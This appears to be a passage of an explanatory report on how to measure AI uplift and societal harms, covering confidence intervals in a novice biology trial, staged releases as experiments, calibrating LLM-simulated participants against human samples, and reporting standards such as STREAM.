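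Finally, a finding of "no significant uplift" is compatible with any uplift up to the top of the confidence interval, even among the trial's own participants. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, that means AI could have made people up to 2.62 times as likely to finish.

A claimed upper bound also becomes less reliable over time, because users gain skill and people can connect a downloaded model to tools it lacked in the trial. A developer could allow for this by giving participants the best tools available and repeating the test later, but it can't test tools that don't exist yet.

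### Staged releases as experiments

Companies often release a product to some users before others. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers are missing an opportunity, because a company that has to release in stages anyway can run an experiment with little extra effort. It would randomly choose which users get a new model first, compare them with those still waiting, and then give the model to everyone.

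Such an experiment studies the product's real users in their normal surroundings, and nobody has to recruit them or ask them to work without AI for months. A company that sells a medical assistant could give an update to a random half of its hospitals and compare how often doctors accept wrong answers, if someone later establishes which answers were wrong. Randomizing hospitals is better than randomizing individual doctors because colleagues share what they learn.

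If a company doesn't randomize the order in which users get a new model, the comparison depends on why some users got it first. Paskov and colleagues mention infrastructure limits, region and user tier as reasons that may have little to do with users' ability or motivation. That seems doubtful for tiers, because people who pay more for a chatbot probably use it more and would differ from other users even without the new model. Regions are better, but a company that releases in only two countries can't separate the model's effect from other differences between the countries.

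Staged releases suit the study of common, moderate and reversible harms, such as over-reliance or a drift in political opinions. They are useless for studying attacks, because a comparison between early and late users would almost certainly miss one extra attack a year among 100 million users, and allowing attacks to happen is an unacceptable way to measure the risk. The delay before late users get access is also usually too short to show how people change after a year of use, and the participants are still all users of one company's product.

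### AI-simulated participants

Some researchers use a language model in place of participants. They give the model a person's age, education and other traits, describe the experiment, and ask how that person would respond. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between using such answers to replace data from people and using them to supplement it.

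The evidence for substituting models for human participants is mixed. Hullman and colleagues describe a project that simulated 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If a model had both of these rates and a researcher used it to screen 100 possible effects, of which 20 are real, it would flag about 16 of the real effects and 66 of the others. Only about a fifth of the flagged effects would be real, which is no better than choosing effects at random.

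Simulated effects also tend to be too large, and simulated answers vary less than people's do. The replication rate in the same project fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Even when most individual answers are accurate, the final estimate can be biased. In a separate test, labels supplied by a language model were 90% accurate but still biased the final estimate by about 30%, because the errors were related to the variables under study.

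Statistical calibration avoids this by using people to correct the model. Researchers run the experiment on a human sample, have the model predict the answers of those same people, and also have it predict the answers of a much larger simulated group. One version of the estimate is

estimate = human average − λ × (model's average for the human sample − model's average for the large group)

where λ is a number that the researchers choose to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose 500 people give an average rating of 52. The model predicts 60 for those 500 and 58 for 10,000 simulated people, and λ is 0.5. The estimate is then 52 − 0.5 × (60 − 58) = 51. The model's predictions are 8 points too high for the people in the sample, but that error cancels out as long as it is the same in both groups. The only information taken from the model is that these 500 people probably give slightly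 higher ratings than average. If the model's predictions were worthless, the best λ would be close to zero and the estimate would be roughly the human average.

In large samples, this method introduces no bias, however bad the model is, and with a well-chosen λ the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human sample alone. The guarantee requires that the simulated people have the same mix of traits as the human sample, or that researchers can reweight them to match, and that the model did not train on the study's answers. The gains so far have been small. In one project, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones helped no more than adding 1,275 human decisions would have. In another, based on two large surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

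The guarantee from calibration covers only the population that the human sample came from. Calibrating on Prolific members, for example, gives a more precise estimate for Prolific members. Hullman and colleagues describe a method that combines calibration with reweighting to reach a different population, but it still needs answers from people and a good model of how those people differ from the target population.

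Researchers can't calculate the correction for attackers, because they have no attackers in the human sample to compare with the model's predictions. Calibrating on recruits would give a result that applies only to recruits. Without calibration, researchers have only the model's prediction of how an attacker behaves, which may be unreliable. When researchers asked models to speak as members of a social group, the answers tended to be closer to what outsiders expected of the group than to what its members said. A simulated terrorist might likewise resemble film portrayals more than real terrorists. A model simulating a novice in an uplift trial would also have to answer without using the biology it learned in training, and may do so badly.

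Simulated participants are more useful before a trial. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using AI agents in pilot studies, where they could cheaply expose confusing instructions or shortcuts that let people finish without doing the task.

### What researchers should report about participants

Under two recent proposals, researchers would report who took part in their studies. One is STREAM, a 2025 standard by McCaslin and colleagues with 28 criteria for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Under STREAM, a developer that compares a model with people should describe who they were, how it recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's. It should also state what score would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it chose that score before seeing the results, since a developer that chooses it afterwards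 can make almost any result look reassuring.

The 28 criteria are for tests of models working alone, but an appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies. It recommends reporting:

- what "novice" or any similar label meant in practice
- participants' age, education and experience of biology or chemistry, and how the researchers recruited them
- how a convenience sample may have affected the results
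- participants' experience with AI and any training they received
- which models they used, and whether the safeguards were on.

The 2026 *Principles* contain 33 guidelines and apply directly to randomised trials. Researchers should name their target population and report how the people they recruited compare with it, overall and in each trial group. They should report how many people they excluded and why, and repeat the analysis with those people included. They should also measure AI skill and subject expertise before random assignment, since these traits are the most likely to change the effect. Finally, they should say where readers should not apply the findings.

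The *Principles* also include a template for stating a result. Applied to the laboratory trial of biology novices, it would read roughly as follows: among 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, access to mid-2025 AI models changed the completion rate for three core tasks from 6.6% to 5.2% (ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with internet access alone, over eight weeks. Claims about attackers, later models or complete weapons projects would need further evidence. The wording is clumsy, but readers would be unlikely to mistake it for a finding that AI can't help terrorists.

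Nobody seems to have audited how many uplift trials meet either set of recommendations, and nobody has yet tested whether following the 2026 guidelines improves a study. Indirect evidence suggests that reporting is poor. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned an attack in detail. McCaslin and colleagues note that some reports say a model scored above the human average without specifying how expert the humans were. McKee's search of AI conference papers found that they usually omitted even participants' pay.

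Developers have a reason to withhold some details of a weapons test, because a full description could help an attacker. STREAM allows them to omit such details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. This is reasonable for details of pathogens and laboratory methods, but the participants' age, education and AI experience would rarely help anyone build a weapon. The laboratory trial shows that researchers can publish this information about participants even when the subject is sensitive.
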